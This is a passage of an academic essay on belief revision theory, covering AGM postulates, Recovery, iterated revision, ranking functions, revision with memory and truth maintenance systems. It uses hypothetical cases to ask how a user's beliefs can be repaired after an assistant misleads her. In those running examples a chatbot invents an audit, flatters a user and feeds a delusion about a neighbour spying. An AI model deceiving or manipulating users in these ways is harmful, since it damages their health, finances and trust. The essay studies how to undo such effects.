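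Some kinds of revision can refuse an input. In screened revision, which David Makinson proposed in 1997, the agent has core beliefs that no input can remove. The agent accepts whatever is consistent with them and ignores the rest. If the user's trust in her doctor and the link are both core beliefs, she ignores the claim that the medicine is unsafe. If only her trust is a core belief, she accepts the claim and gives up the link. But if one of the core beliefs of the woman with the neighbour is now that he is spying, she will ignore every correction that contradicts it.

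Selective revision lets the agent accept part of an input. A function f trims the input before an ordinary revision takes place:

K ∘ p = K \* f(p)

If the assistant tells the user that the medicine is unsafe and that her doctor knows this, f might keep only the claim about the medicine.

Credibility-limited revision sorts inputs by whether they belong to a set C of credible sentences:

K ? p = K \* p if p ∈ C, and K ? p = K otherwise

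*System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) adds a lower level of credibility. An agent who receives a claim at this level stops believing the opposite but doesn't start believing the claim. *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision* (2019) has a similar middle category called allowable information. This seems a sensible way to treat an unsourced warning about a medicine. The user would stop assuming that the medicine is safe, without concluding that it is dangerous, and could ask a pharmacist.

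Someone still has to supply the core beliefs, the function f or the set C, because logic doesn't determine any of them. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) describes C as the set of sentences that the agent deems acceptable. The usual postulates restrict only its general shape. For instance, logically equivalent sentences have to be equally credible, and a postulate in *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) requires an agent who accepts a claim to accept every more general claim.

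Such conditions allow a completely gullible agent, who finds every consistent sentence credible and so revises just as AGM prescribes. They also allow an agent who refuses anything that contradicts her current beliefs. To do better than either, an assistant would need evidence from outside the logic, such as a drug regulator's warnings or the track record of whoever made the claim.

Even the general properties of C are open to dispute. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* allows that an agent may reasonably reject a claim on its own but accept it with an explanation. People learn surprising truths this way, but a persuasive chatbot could also lead someone to accept a false claim they had initially rejected, since it can always produce another explanation.

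### Protecting an implanted belief

Suppose the user has accepted a false claim. AGM measures change from the agent's current belief set, wherever its contents came from, and Gärdenfors notes that a belief set can contain sentences that have no justification. If one person learned from a pharmacist that a medicine is unsafe and another learned it from a chatbot that was flattering her, the theory treats them alike as long as they have the same beliefs and the same entrenchment. By week six, the beliefs that the neighbour owns a camera and that he is spying have the same claim to protection.

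This gives an odd result when the woman's friend mentions that the neighbour works night shifts. A man who works nights can also be a spy, so the remark doesn't contradict her suspicion, and Vacuity requires her to add the new fact and keep everything she already believed. In a model with credences, the remark could have lowered her confidence that he is a spy. A full belief has no confidence to lower. It could become less entrenched, but the basic postulates don't require that.

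Forms of revision that let an agent refuse inputs don't help here, because they usually treat whatever she already believes as credible. Once she holds the false belief, she can't refuse a message that repeats it, but she may be able to refuse one that contradicts it.

Entrenchment may even favour the false belief. Gärdenfors proposed that people should first give up beliefs with little explanatory power, so a scientist would give up a single observation before a law of nature. But a delusion can explain a lot. "My neighbour is watching me" accounts for the camera, the drawn curtains and the lights at three in the morning, whereas each innocent explanation accounts for only one of them. If the woman ranked her beliefs by how much they seem to explain, her belief that she is being watched would be among the last she gave up.

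### Withdrawing the false belief

Now suppose the assistant learns that its claim about the medicine was wrong and retracts it. It is asking the user to contract by "the medicine is unsafe". One might hope this would restore her earlier beliefs, including her trust in the doctor and her confidence in the medicine.

Contraction can't restore her earlier beliefs, because under the inclusion postulate it can only remove beliefs. Her belief set after the assistant persuaded her, K′, contains "the medicine is unsafe" and "my doctor is not reliable". It can't consistently contain the opposite of either, so its contraction can't contain them. She ends up with no view about the medicine and without her trust in the doctor. If someone then told her that the medicine is safe, she might regain that trust, depending on how the theory handles a series of revisions.

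She may not even lose her distrust of her doctor when the assistant retracts its false claim. In a belief set, "my doctor is not reliable" is a belief like any other, although she only inferred it from that claim. The postulates allow her to withdraw the claim and keep the inference, which is the most harmful effect of the claim.

Recovery doesn't help here, because it lets us "undo" contractions, as Gärdenfors puts it, rather than revisions. If the user gives up "the medicine is unsafe" and then comes to believe it again, Recovery guarantees that she returns to K′, the belief set the assistant's mistake had left her with. None of the postulates guarantees that a contraction will undo a revision.

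Some everyday cases support Recovery. *Belief Change* (Fermé and Hansson 2018) gives an example in which you believe you have your latchkey on you, feel in the usual pocket, don't find it, and stop believing you have it. Half a second later you find the key, and you seem to have all your original beliefs back.

In the Cleopatra case, by contrast, you learn that the book was a novel and stop believing that she had a child. A reliable source then tells you that she did have one. You should believe this, but not that she had both a son and a daughter, since only the novel said so. Recovery, however, restores your beliefs in the son and the daughter as well.

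This happens because, under Recovery, you never fully discard what the book told you. For "she had a son" to return when you add "she had a child", your contracted belief set must have contained the sentence "if she had a child, she had a son". The same goes for the daughter. The novel was your only source for these sentences, yet Recovery requires you to keep them.

In the encyclopedia's other counterexample, you believe that George is a mass murderer, and therefore that he is a criminal. You then give up the belief that he is a criminal, so you must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Later you learn that George is a shoplifter. You now believe again that he is a criminal, so by Recovery you must also conclude that he is a mass murderer.

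A delusion could return in the same way. Suppose the woman believes that her neighbour watches her through hidden cameras, and the assistant persuades her to give up the belief that he watches her at all. In spring she catches him watching her once over the hedge. She now believes again that he watches her, and if her beliefs obey Recovery, she also believes again in the hidden cameras.

Rott points out that the effects of Recovery disappear when contraction is only a step towards revision, as in the Levi identity. Theorists who care mainly about revision can therefore ignore the problem. But Recovery matters for an assistant that retracts a claim, because retraction is contraction by itself.

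Dropping the postulate is hard if beliefs still form a belief set. The best-known attempt is severe withdrawal, which Rott developed with Maurice Pagnucco. Under it, for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other. A scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* ought to be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but severe withdrawal doesn't allow this. The encyclopedia still lists finding a plausible contraction of belief sets without Recovery as an open problem.

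Belief bases avoid this problem. If your base contains "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", then contracting by "she had a child" removes both. The sentence "if she had a child, she had a son" was not in the base and followed only from "she had a son", so it disappears too. If you later add "she had a child", neither of the original beliefs comes back. In place of Recovery, a postulate called Relevance prevents needless losses. Roughly, it permits you to remove a sentence from the base only if that sentence helped to imply the belief you are giving up.

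A belief base also improves the result for the user with the medicine, although it doesn't fully repair the damage:

| | Her belief base |
|---|---|
| At the start | r, r → s |
| After the assistant persuades her | r → s, ¬s |
| After it retracts the claim | r → s |

Her distrust is gone because it followed only from the assistant's claim and the link. But her trust hasn't come back, because the revision deleted it and the last line contains no trace of it. Someone would have to give her a reason to trust her doctor again, or the assistant would need a record of what the false claim had displaced.

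### When the world has changed

AGM grew partly out of the philosophy of science, where it is reasonable to assume that the laws of physics stay the same while a scientist changes her mind about them. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon worked out a separate set of postulates for update, in which beliefs change because the world has changed. Friedman and Halpern illustrate the difference with a database that lists table 7 in office 1 and then receives the entry "table 7 is in office 2". The new entry calls for revision if the old one was a mistake, and for update if someone has moved the table.

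Revision and update can lead to different conclusions from the same words. In the encyclopedia's example, you know that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If you learn that there is a book on it, you can conclude that there is no magazine, because revision eliminates the possibilities that don't fit. If you learn instead that someone has since put a book on the table, you can't conclude anything about the magazine, because update changes each possible situation separately. If the table already had a book on it, there is still no magazine, but if it had a magazine, it now has both.

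The choice between revising and updating would have made a large difference to the user and her doctor. Suppose the doctor prescribed the medicine in March, and in June the user started taking another drug that interacts badly with it. If the assistant tells her in July that the medicine is unsafe and she revises, she concludes that it was unsafe all along and that her doctor isn't reliable. If she updates, she can conclude that it was safe in March and no longer is, which gives her no reason to distrust the doctor.

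Restoring a snapshot from March would be dangerous here, because it would bring back the belief that the medicine is safe for her.

Dating the sentences in a snapshot would remove part of this danger. Friedman and Halpern argue that revision doesn't need an unchanging world, only sentences whose truth doesn't change. The truth of "the medicine was safe for her in March", for example, doesn't change if the medicine later becomes unsafe. Restoring a snapshot of dated sentences would therefore bring back only claims about March, and the user would still have to work out which of them hold in July. Update isn't a safe default either, because Friedman and Halpern show that it always explains a surprising observation by a recent change. If the medicine had been unsafe from the start, a user who updated would wrongly conclude that it had only just become unsafe, and would keep trusting the judgement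 that put her on it.

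## Reversing a series of changes

Suppose the assistant, instead of only retracting its claim about the medicine, finds good evidence that the medicine is safe and tells the user so. She has revised her beliefs twice, first by a falsehood and then by its opposite. AGM doesn't guarantee that the second revision restores the beliefs she had before the conversation, including her trust in her doctor, although one would expect it to.

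According to Fermé and Hansson (2018) in *Iterated Change*, an AGM revision uses a selection function or an entrenchment ordering to reach a new belief set, but doesn't provide a new one for the next change. Spohn (1988) had already concluded in *Ordinal conditional functions* that AGM can generally account for only one step of revision.

A second user shows why the belief set alone isn't enough to reverse a change. She believes that the same medicine is safe because her sister takes it, but she thinks her doctor is unreliable. When the assistant tells both women that the medicine is unsafe, both end up believing that it is unsafe and that their doctor is unreliable, so their belief sets are now identical. When they learn that the medicine is safe after all, the first woman should trust her doctor again and the second shouldn't. A rule that uses only the belief set and the new input has to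 give both women the same new beliefs. Friedman and Halpern call the assumption that revision depends only on the belief set "the culprit".

What the women still differ in is how plausible they find the possibilities they have ruled out. With two questions at issue there are four possibilities, and the first woman ranks them like this, from most to least plausible:

1. The medicine is safe and her doctor is reliable.
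2. The medicine is unsafe and her doctor is unreliable.
3. The medicine is unsafe and her doctor is reliable.
4. The medicine is safe and her doctor is unreliable.

She believes whatever is true in the most plausible possibility, or in all of the most plausible ones if several tie. To revise, she looks for the most plausible possibility in which the input is true. That is possibility 2 whether she learns that the medicine is unsafe or that her doctor is unreliable, so in either case she stops believing that the medicine is safe and stops trusting her doctor.

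The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that revision with an ordering of this kind corresponds exactly to revision with entrenchment. AGM lacks a rule for how the ordering should change along with the beliefs.

### Four postulates for repeated revision

*On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Darwiche and Pearl, 1997) gives the best-known constraints on such a rule. Below, Ψ is a belief state, Ψ \* p is the belief state after revising Ψ by p, and Bel(Ψ) is the belief set of Ψ.

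| | In symbols | In words | Effect on the ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | If q implies p, Bel((Ψ \* p) \* q) = Bel(Ψ \* q) | A more specific input makes an earlier, vaguer one redundant | Possibilities where p is true keep their order among themselves |
| C2 | If q implies ¬p, Bel((Ψ \* p) \* q) = Bel(Ψ \* q) | An input that contradicts an earlier one cancels its effect on belief | Possibilities where p is false keep their order among themselves |
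| C3 | If p ∈ Bel(Ψ \* q), then p ∈ Bel((Ψ \* p) \* q) | If q alone would lead her to believe p, she also believes p after learning p and then q | A p-possibility that was ahead of a ¬p-possibility stays ahead |
| C4 | If ¬p ∉ Bel(Ψ \* q), then ¬p ∉ Bel((Ψ \* p) \* q) | Learning p can't help to defeat p | A p-possibility that was at least level with a ¬p-possibility stays at least level |

In *Non-monotonic Reasoning and the Reversibility of Belief Change*, Hunter (2013) illustrates C1 with someone who learns that an object is a tree and then that it is a pine tree. She should end up with the same beliefs as if she had learned straight away that it was a pine tree. In *On the logic of theory change iteration of KM-update*, Fermé and Gonçalves (2023) say that the four postulates have become the standard and that researchers almost always compare new proposals with them.

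### When a correction restores the old beliefs

C2 is the postulate that bears on undoing a mistake. Let p be "the medicine is safe", and suppose the assistant persuades the user of ¬p and then of p. Because p contradicts ¬p, C2 gives

Bel((Ψ \* ¬p) \* p) = Bel(Ψ \* p)

The user ends up with the beliefs she would have had if she had heard only the correction. If she believed p at the start, the correction alone would not have changed her belief set, since under Vacuity she would only add p and its consequences, which she already believed. So Bel(Ψ \* p) = Bel(Ψ), and she gets back all her old beliefs, including her trust in her doctor, while the second woman gets back her distrust.

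The result is different for someone who had no view about p. Here Bel(Ψ \* p) = Bel(Ψ) + p, which contains p, a belief she didn't have before. The woman with the neighbour is such a case, because she started out unsure. If the assistant convinces her that he is spying and later that he isn't, she ends up believing he isn't, which she didn't believe in week one and for which the assistant may have no evidence.

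For her, a retraction would do better. Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, show that under fairly weak conditions, someone who had no view about a claim, then accepted it, and then contracted by it has exactly the beliefs she started with. They also show that the AGM postulates rule this out for someone who had believed the opposite, because a contraction can't put the opposite back. Which message restores the user's beliefs therefore depends on what she believed before the assistant interfered:

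| Before the false claim | After a retraction | After an accepted correction |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the opposite | No view, and trust in the doctor still missing | Old beliefs back |
| Had no view | Old beliefs back | Old beliefs, plus a new belief in the opposite |

An assistant that didn't record which row its user was in can't tell which message to send.

### Objections to C2

C2 can remove too many beliefs. Suppose the assistant says, "Your neighbour works nights, and he is watching you", and the woman treats this as one input. If she then learns that he isn't watching her, this contradicts the input as a whole, so under C2 she believes only what she would have believed without the message. She therefore also stops believing that he works nights, although nothing has cast doubt on it. Chopra and colleagues reply that this doesn't happen if she takes in the two claims one at a time.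 They also think the result is reasonable when a single source makes a compound statement and later contradicts it. With a chatbot, though, someone has to decide how to divide a long reply into inputs, and under C2 that decision affects what the user still believes after a correction.

Chopra and colleagues have their own objection to C2. Suppose you believe that George is an armed robber, and that if he isn't, he has probably at least owned a gun illegally. A detective tells you that he has no criminal record. She then corrects herself, saying she has found a misplaced file on him that can only have come from the stack for illegal gun possession or the stack for shoplifting. C2 requires you to conclude that the file is for illegal gun possession, because it preserves the order in which you ranked George's possible crimes before the detective said anything. Chopra and colleagues think this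 conclusion is clearly too strong for the evidence.

The example raises a difficulty for using C2 to restore beliefs. C2 restores the user's trust in her doctor because it preserves the order of the possibilities she has stopped considering, and it does so even if she had no good grounds for that order. Chopra and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition. When someone accepts a claim, the most plausible possibilities in which it is false should remain the most plausible of that kind, but the order of the rest may change. If the person had previously believed the claim was false, a correction still restores their old beliefs, so the restoration result doesn't depend on accepting C2 in full.

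A condition that goes back to Rohit Parikh requires revision to leave beliefs unrelated to the input unchanged. For example, a message about a medicine should not change the user's beliefs about her sister's job. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* proves that the Darwiche–Pearl postulates conflict with this condition. A designer who wants corrections to restore old beliefs and leave unrelated ones alone therefore can't simply adopt both the postulates and Parikh's condition.

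### Old beliefs in a new order

Even when a correction restores every belief, it may not restore the belief state. Two well-known revision rules satisfy all four postulates. Lexicographic revision, which Abhaya Nayak proposed, moves every possibility in which the input is true ahead of every possibility in which it is false, and keeps the old order within each group. Applied to the medicine, it gives this:

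| | Most plausible | Second | Third | Least plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | safe, reliable | unsafe, unreliable | unsafe, reliable | safe, unreliable |
| After "unsafe" | unsafe, unreliable | unsafe, reliable | safe, reliable | safe, unreliable |
| After "safe" | safe, reliable | safe, unreliable | unsafe, unreliable | unsafe, reliable |

The user again believes that the medicine is safe and her doctor reliable, so anyone who asked her what she believes would find nothing wrong. But suppose she now learns that her doctor really is unreliable. At the start, this would have made her stop believing that the medicine is safe. Now the most plausible possibility in which her doctor is unreliable is one in which the medicine is safe, so she still believes it is safe and presumably keeps taking it.

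The correction causes this, not the false claim. Liberatore (2024) proves in *Can we forget how we learned?* that under lexicographic revision an input becomes redundant once the agent learns its negation. So the ordering in the last row is exactly the one she would have if she had never heard the false claim and someone had just told her, "The medicine is safe." Lexicographic revision puts that message above all her earlier assumptions about how the medicine's safety depends on her doctor.

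Craig Boutilier's natural revision moves to the top only the most plausible possibilities in which the input is true, and leaves the rest of the ordering alone. After "unsafe", the order from most to least plausible is unsafe and unreliable; safe and reliable; unsafe and reliable; safe and unreliable. After "safe", the first two swap places, which restores the original ordering.

This is partly luck, because it depends on the most plausible unsafe possibility having started in second place. Take a user who thinks the medicine's safety has little to do with her doctor, and who starts with this order, from most to least plausible: safe and reliable; safe and unreliable; unsafe and unreliable; unsafe and reliable. After natural revision by "unsafe" and then by "safe", the second and third possibilities have swapped. If she now learned that her doctor was unreliable, she would conclude that the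 medicine is unsafe, whereas at the start she would have gone on believing it was safe.

Natural revision also makes people forget things too easily, and the four postulates allow this. Suppose the woman believes that her neighbour's camera is a dummy. She has no view about whether he works days or nights, and learning that the camera was real wouldn't give her one. She then learns that he works nights, and natural revision moves only the possibility with a dummy camera and night shifts to the front. Night and day shifts are still tied among the possibilities with a real camera, so when she learns that the camera is real, she no longer has a view about his hours.

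Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, rule it out with a further postulate, usually called Independence:

If ¬p ∉ Bel(Ψ \* q), then p ∈ Bel((Ψ \* p) \* q)

Learning that the camera is real wouldn't by itself have made the woman deny that he works nights, so Independence requires her to keep believing that he does if she learned it first. Booth and Meyer's restrained revision is one rule that satisfies Independence. It first uses the input to break ties throughout the ordering, which Odile Papini had studied as "backwards revision", and then applies natural revision. Under this rule, the woman still believes in the night shifts, but a later correction can't recreate the ties that the first input broke.

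### Why an ordering can't always be reversed

Hunter set out to test whether someone could design a better rule, and defines reversibility as "What we learn, we can unlearn." For every change there should be a second input that undoes it, and both inputs should concern the same proposition. Otherwise, Hunter says, we could "cheat" by using information about the starting state to pick inputs that lead back to it.

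The proof needs only two starting orderings, each held by one user in the medicine example. Both users think it most plausible that the medicine is safe and the doctor reliable. The first user finds the other three possibilities equally plausible. The second ranks the two unsafe possibilities joint second and "safe, unreliable" last. If they had learned at this point that the doctor was unreliable, the first would have had no view about whether the medicine was safe, and the second would have believed it unsafe.

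Both then learn that the medicine is unsafe. C1 keeps the two unsafe possibilities level with each other, and they must come first because the users now believe the input. C2 keeps "safe, reliable" ahead of "safe, unreliable". Both users therefore end up with the same ordering. Any later message about the medicine will affect both orderings in the same way, so it can't return each user to her own starting point. This holds for any rule that satisfies C1 and C2.

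An assistant that restores a user's beliefs from a snapshot does what Hunter calls cheating. That is a fair complaint about a theory of how a mind changes in response to evidence, but it gives a designer no reason to avoid snapshots. The proof means that the assistant has to save the information in advance, because it can't always work out the earlier ordering from the later one.

### Ranking functions

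Spohn traces the problem to the ordering, which discards the distances between possibilities. When revision moves some possibilities and leaves a gap, the ordering closes up, and nobody can tell afterwards where the gap was. Spohn also objects that neither rule accounts for how reliable an input is. Lexicographic revision treats every input as maximally certain, while natural revision treats every input as barely reliable. Under natural revision, if the user in the original example accepts that her medicine is unsafe and a friend then assures her that her doctor is reliable, she immediately returns to believing that the medicine is safe.

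Spohn's solution is to give each possibility a number, its rank, which measures how strongly the person disbelieves it. At least one possibility has rank 0. The rank of a claim, κ(p), is the lowest rank of any possibility in which the claim is true. A person believes p if κ(¬p) is above 0, and κ(¬p) is then the firmness of her belief. An input consists of a claim p and the firmness n with which she is to believe it. Revision works as follows:

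- For each possibility in which p is true, subtract κ(p) from its rank.
- For each possibility in which p is false, subtract κ(¬p) from its rank and add n.

Give the user's four possibilities the ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3. She then believes that the medicine is safe with firmness 1, because the lowest rank of any unsafe possibility is 1. Suppose she accepts the false claim with firmness 2:

| | safe, reliable | unsafe, unreliable | unsafe, reliable | safe, unreliable |
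|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After "unsafe", firmness 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Then "safe", firmness 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Or "safe", firmness 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

A correction with firmness 1 restores the original ranks exactly, however firmly she had accepted the false claim. A more convincing correction, with firmness 5, is worse for restoring her belief state because it restores her beliefs but not her ranks. If she then learns that her doctor is unreliable, she keeps believing that the medicine is safe, as she did under lexicographic revision.

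Ranks also make it possible to reverse a change when the user was undecided beforehand. A correction with firmness 0 puts both sides of the question at rank 0, so she suspends judgement again.

Huber (2014) presents ranking theory as the solution to the problem of repeated revision, and the theory makes every such change reversible in principle. But reversing a change requires knowing the original firmness, which can't be recovered from the current ranks. If the user had started with firmness 4 instead of 1, with the unsafe possibilities at ranks 4 and 5, she would have had the same ranks of 2, 0, 1 and 5 after the false claim. Someone must therefore have recorded the original firmness before the claim arrived.

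Giving every input the same firmness doesn't avoid this. One rule in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) is in effect Spohn's rule with the firmness always set to 1. It returns this user to 0, 1, 2 and 3, but only because her original firmness happened to be 1. Camargo points out that the rule can even weaken a belief when someone confirms it. A user who already believed with firmness 2 that the medicine was safe would drop to firmness 1 on hearing that it was.

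Another of Camargo's rules puts all possibilities that contradict the input at the same rank. Under this rule, revising by a claim and then by its negation erases all differences between people's ranks, as long as they consider the same possibilities. The user with the medicine would end up believing it is safe and having no view about her doctor, and so would everyone else who had heard the same two messages.

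### How much history to keep

Fermé and Hansson classify rules for repeated revision by how much of the past they retain, and Fermé and Gonçalves repeat this classification. Rules without memory revise a given belief set in the same way however the person came to hold it, so they can't distinguish between the two women who had different views of their doctor. Under rules with partial memory, a person's earlier beliefs affect how she revises later, but her belief state doesn't contain enough information to identify them. Most published rules, including lexicographic and natural revision, have partial memory. Only rules with full memory preserve the complete history of changes, which makes it possible to roll back earlier revisions.

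Full memory can be a series of snapshots or a list of inputs. Snapshots are enough for a rollback. A list of inputs, with the starting state and the revision rule, is enough to reconstruct any earlier state and to work out states the person was never in, such as the one she would have reached without a particular message. Rott (1999), in *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief*, builds the list into the theory by treating a belief state as a function that takes whole sequences of inputs.

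Salem Benferhat, Didier Dubois and Odile Papini published a reversible method of this kind in 1999, which encodes the ordering in polynomials that record the sequence of observations. The idea is easier to see with strings of digits. Each possibility's string begins as its starting rank, and each new input adds a 0 to the front if the input is true in that possibility or a 1 if it is false. The possibility with the lowest string is the most plausible, and the result is the same as with lexicographic revision.

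Suppose that the user first hears the false claim that her medicine is unsafe, and then learns, truthfully, that a regulator has suspended her doctor for careless prescribing, so that he is unreliable:

| Possibility | "Unreliable" (newest) | "Unsafe" | Starting rank | String |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, reliable | 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |
| unsafe, unreliable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 001 |
| unsafe, reliable | 1 | 0 | 2 | 102 |
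| safe, unreliable | 0 | 1 | 3 | 013 |

The assistant now discovers its mistake. If it rolls back her beliefs by deleting both columns of inputs, she trusts a suspended doctor. If it adds "The medicine is safe" as a correction, she believes that the medicine is safe and the doctor unreliable, which is appropriate only if the assistant has evidence about the medicine. Selective removal deletes only the "unsafe" column. The strings become 10, 01, 12 and 03, and the lowest belongs to "unsafe, unreliable".

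After the assistant has removed the claim that the medicine is unsafe, the user still believes it. This is the right result, because she would have drawn the same conclusion from the suspension if the assistant had never said anything. Her only reason to trust the medicine was her doctor. An assistant that judged its success by whether the false belief was gone would count this as a failure.

Deleting inputs that no longer matter would save space in a long history. However, Liberatore shows that checking whether the oldest input has become redundant is coNP-complete even when there are only two inputs, so no known method is fast in every case. Deleting a redundant input can also make a later change impossible to reverse correctly. Once the user has learned that the medicine is safe, the earlier input "unsafe" has no effect on her current ordering, so a program could delete it. If the correction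 then turns out to be wrong and the warning true, removing the correction returns her to the starting ordering, without the warning.

Storing the inputs also doesn't determine how she should respond to them. In *Putting More Dynamics in Revision with Memory*, Konieczny and Pino Pérez worry that their earlier operators with memory are too conservative, because the agent's revision policy never changes. Someone who has just found out that a chatbot misled her for six weeks, for example, should become slower to believe it.

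### Removing one piece of evidence

Selective removal is simplest with credences written as odds. Suppose the woman starts with odds of 1:1 that her neighbour is spying. The chatbot's false claim about the camera multiplies the odds by 9, and the friend's true remark about the night shifts multiplies them by 1/2. Her odds are now 9:2.

| What happens next | Odds of spying | Credence |
|---|---|---|
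| Nothing | 9:2 | 0.82 |
| Rollback to the start | 1:1 | 0.50 |
| Removal of the false claim only | 1:2 | 0.33 |

Removing the false claim means dividing by 9. That rightly leaves her less suspicious than she was at the start, because she has learned something in the neighbour's favour.

The order of the messages makes no difference here, because multiplying the factors gives the same result in any order. Spohn thinks this should be the normal case, since information usually just accumulates, and he objects to lexicographic and natural revision because their results depend on the order of the inputs. Ranks can behave like odds if each input adds a fixed number to the ranks of the possibilities it counts against, instead of setting how firmly the user holds the belief. Subtracting the same number removes the input. The assistant then needs to know how far its message moved the user, but not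 how firmly she held the belief before.

Division gives the right answer only if the false claim didn't change how she read the later evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that he is spying, B the bogus claim and E the friend's remark. The condition is

P(E | H, B) / P(E | ¬H, B) = P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)

In words, the remark has to favour or count against spying to the same degree whether or not she has accepted the claim. Suppose the chatbot also told her that people who spy on their neighbours often pretend to work nights. When her friend mentions the night shifts, she takes this as a cover story, and her odds double to 18:1 instead of halving. Dividing by 9 then gives 2:1, four times the 1:2 she would have reached without the chatbot. Rolling her odds back to 1:1 would have come closer.

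To get to 1:2, she has to go back to what her friend said and weigh it again without the chatbot's theory. For this, the record has to include the remark itself and show that her reading of it depended on the false claim. An entry that says only "odds doubled in week four" is not enough.

Learning that the claim was false is also evidence. If the chatbot made five other claims about the neighbour, and each raised her odds because she assumed the chatbot was honest, then learning that it made this one up should reduce the weight of the other five. Dividing by 9 leaves them at full weight. And if the claim about the camera frightened her into avoiding the neighbour from week three on, she may have missed a conversation in which he would have explained the lights. Her odds contain no factor for that conversation, so the assistant can't correct them by removing or reweighting the factors already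 there.

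## Withdrawing beliefs whose reasons have failed

Odds measure how sure the woman is that her neighbour is spying, but they don't show which of her beliefs she inferred from others. If a false claim has affected how she interpreted everything she heard afterwards, the assistant needs a record of her reasons. Truth maintenance systems keep such a record and use it to decide which beliefs to withdraw.

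In *The dynamics of belief systems* (1992), Gärdenfors gives a malfunctioning measuring instrument as an example of when people have to give up beliefs, which the theory calls contraction. Suppose you find out in June that your blood pressure monitor has been faulty since March. You should stop believing its readings from that period and whatever you concluded from them, but you have no reason to give up the other things you've learned since March. A belief is suspect if it came from the faulty monitor, and its date is at most a clue to whether it did.

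Withdrawing beliefs whose reasons have failed suits an assistant that has found its own mistake, because it can give the user an explanation she can check. The assistant can tell her that she based a belief on something it made up, which bears on whether she should still hold that belief. Pointing out that she didn't hold it in week one gives her no reason to drop it.

*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) states the rule behind such systems: a person should hold a non-basic belief if and only if at least one noncircular argument leads to it from basic beliefs. When one reason for a non-basic belief fails, the person should therefore keep the belief if an independent reason remains, and give it up if none does.

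### Beliefs marked in or out

Doyle's 1979 program represents each belief as a node, which is "in" if the program currently accepts the belief and "out" if it doesn't. A belief that is out isn't necessarily false, because "The fund is safe" and "The fund is not safe" are separate nodes, and both are out if the program has no reason for either.

A reason, or justification, has the form (I, O, c). It supports the node c as long as every node in the list I is in and every node in the list O is out. If both lists are empty, c is a premise, which the program accepts unconditionally. A node in O works like an "unless", so the program can assume c until it learns otherwise.

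Take a user who is thinking of putting her savings into a property fund. On Monday she has no view about it. On Tuesday a chatbot tells her that an outside firm has audited the fund, on Wednesday a financial adviser recommends it, and she concludes that it is safe. Her reasons might look like this:

| | Must be in | Must be out | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | – | – | The chatbot said the fund was audited |
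| R2 | The chatbot said the fund was audited | The chatbot was wrong about the audit | The fund was audited |
| R3 | The fund was audited | – | The fund is safe |
| R4 | – | – | The adviser recommended the fund |
| R5 | The adviser recommended the fund | The adviser is mistaken | The fund is safe |

On Thursday the chatbot admits that it made up the audit. The program then relabels the nodes:

1. It adds "The chatbot was wrong about the audit" as a premise, so that node comes in.
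2. R2 now fails, and since nothing else supports "The fund was audited", that node goes out.
3. R3 fails as a result.
4. R5 still holds, so "The fund is safe" stays in.

"The chatbot said the fund was audited" also stays in. The user remembers the conversation, and the record doesn't pretend that it never happened.

Suppose instead that the adviser had relied on the same chatbot, so that her recommendation counts as evidence only if the audit took place. R5 should then require "The fund was audited" to be in. When that node goes out, R3 and R5 both fail, so "The fund is safe" goes out too. The user again has no view about the fund, though she now knows that her adviser relied on the chatbot.

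The ban on circular arguments matters most for delusional spirals. Suppose the chatbot's claim about the camera convinced the woman that her neighbour is watching her. She inferred that he draws his curtains to hide equipment, and later cited the hidden equipment as proof that he is watching. If the chatbot withdraws its claim about the camera, her beliefs about the watching and the equipment still support each other. They are consistent, so AGM gives her no reason to drop either. Doyle's program looks for a chain of reasons that starts from premises, finds none, and marks both beliefs out. Her belief that the curtains are drawn stays in, because she has seen them.

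Sometimes the same reasons allow more than one labelling. If the program accepts p unless q is in, and accepts q unless p is in, it can accept either but not both. Doyle designed the program to change the previous labelling as little as possible, but it only approximates this because finding the closest labelling can take too long.

### Tracing a contradiction

Suppose the chatbot admits nothing, but on Thursday the user looks up the regulator's register and finds that the fund has never had an audit. She records this as a premise. The program doesn't interpret the sentences in its nodes, so someone has to record that "The fund was audited" and "The fund has never had an audit" contradict each other.

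The program then traces the reasons for the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it, meaning the beliefs the program holds only because something else is out. Here the only assumption is "The fund was audited", which the program accepted as long as the chatbot wasn't wrong. The program defeats this assumption by adding a reason to believe that the chatbot was wrong, and relabels the nodes as before. If it finds several assumptions, it picks one that doesn't depend on the others. Doyle calls this procedure dependency-directed backtracking.

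Backtracking never removes a premise. If someone had entered "The fund was audited" as a premise on Tuesday, without the "unless", the program would have had no belief it could withdraw and would have left the contradiction in place. Whoever writes the record therefore decides in advance which of the user's beliefs the program can withdraw to resolve a contradiction.

### Listing the assumptions behind each belief

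Doyle's program holds only one labelling at a time. To find out whether the user would still think the fund safe if she stopped trusting her adviser, it would have to change the labels, and it has no direct way to change them back. De Kleer (1986) reports in *An Assumption-based TMS* that programmers sometimes worked around this by saving a snapshot of every node and resetting the whole database from it.

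His objection to the practice, made forty years before Belief Versioning, applies to that too. A program can't easily carry over what it learns after one snapshot to another. Snapshots also bring back chronological backtracking, in which a program undoes its latest choice first, whether or not that choice contributed to the problem. De Kleer illustrates the waste with a small puzzle with three two-way choices. Trying every combination takes 24 demanding calculations, and chronological backtracking takes 14. Eight of those 14 are easy to avoid, mostly by recording what depends on what.

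In de Kleer's own system, an assumption is a decision to take something for granted, and an environment is a set of assumptions. A belief holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded reasons. The system gives each belief a label, a list of environments that meets four conditions:

- Consistent: no environment in the label leads to a contradiction.
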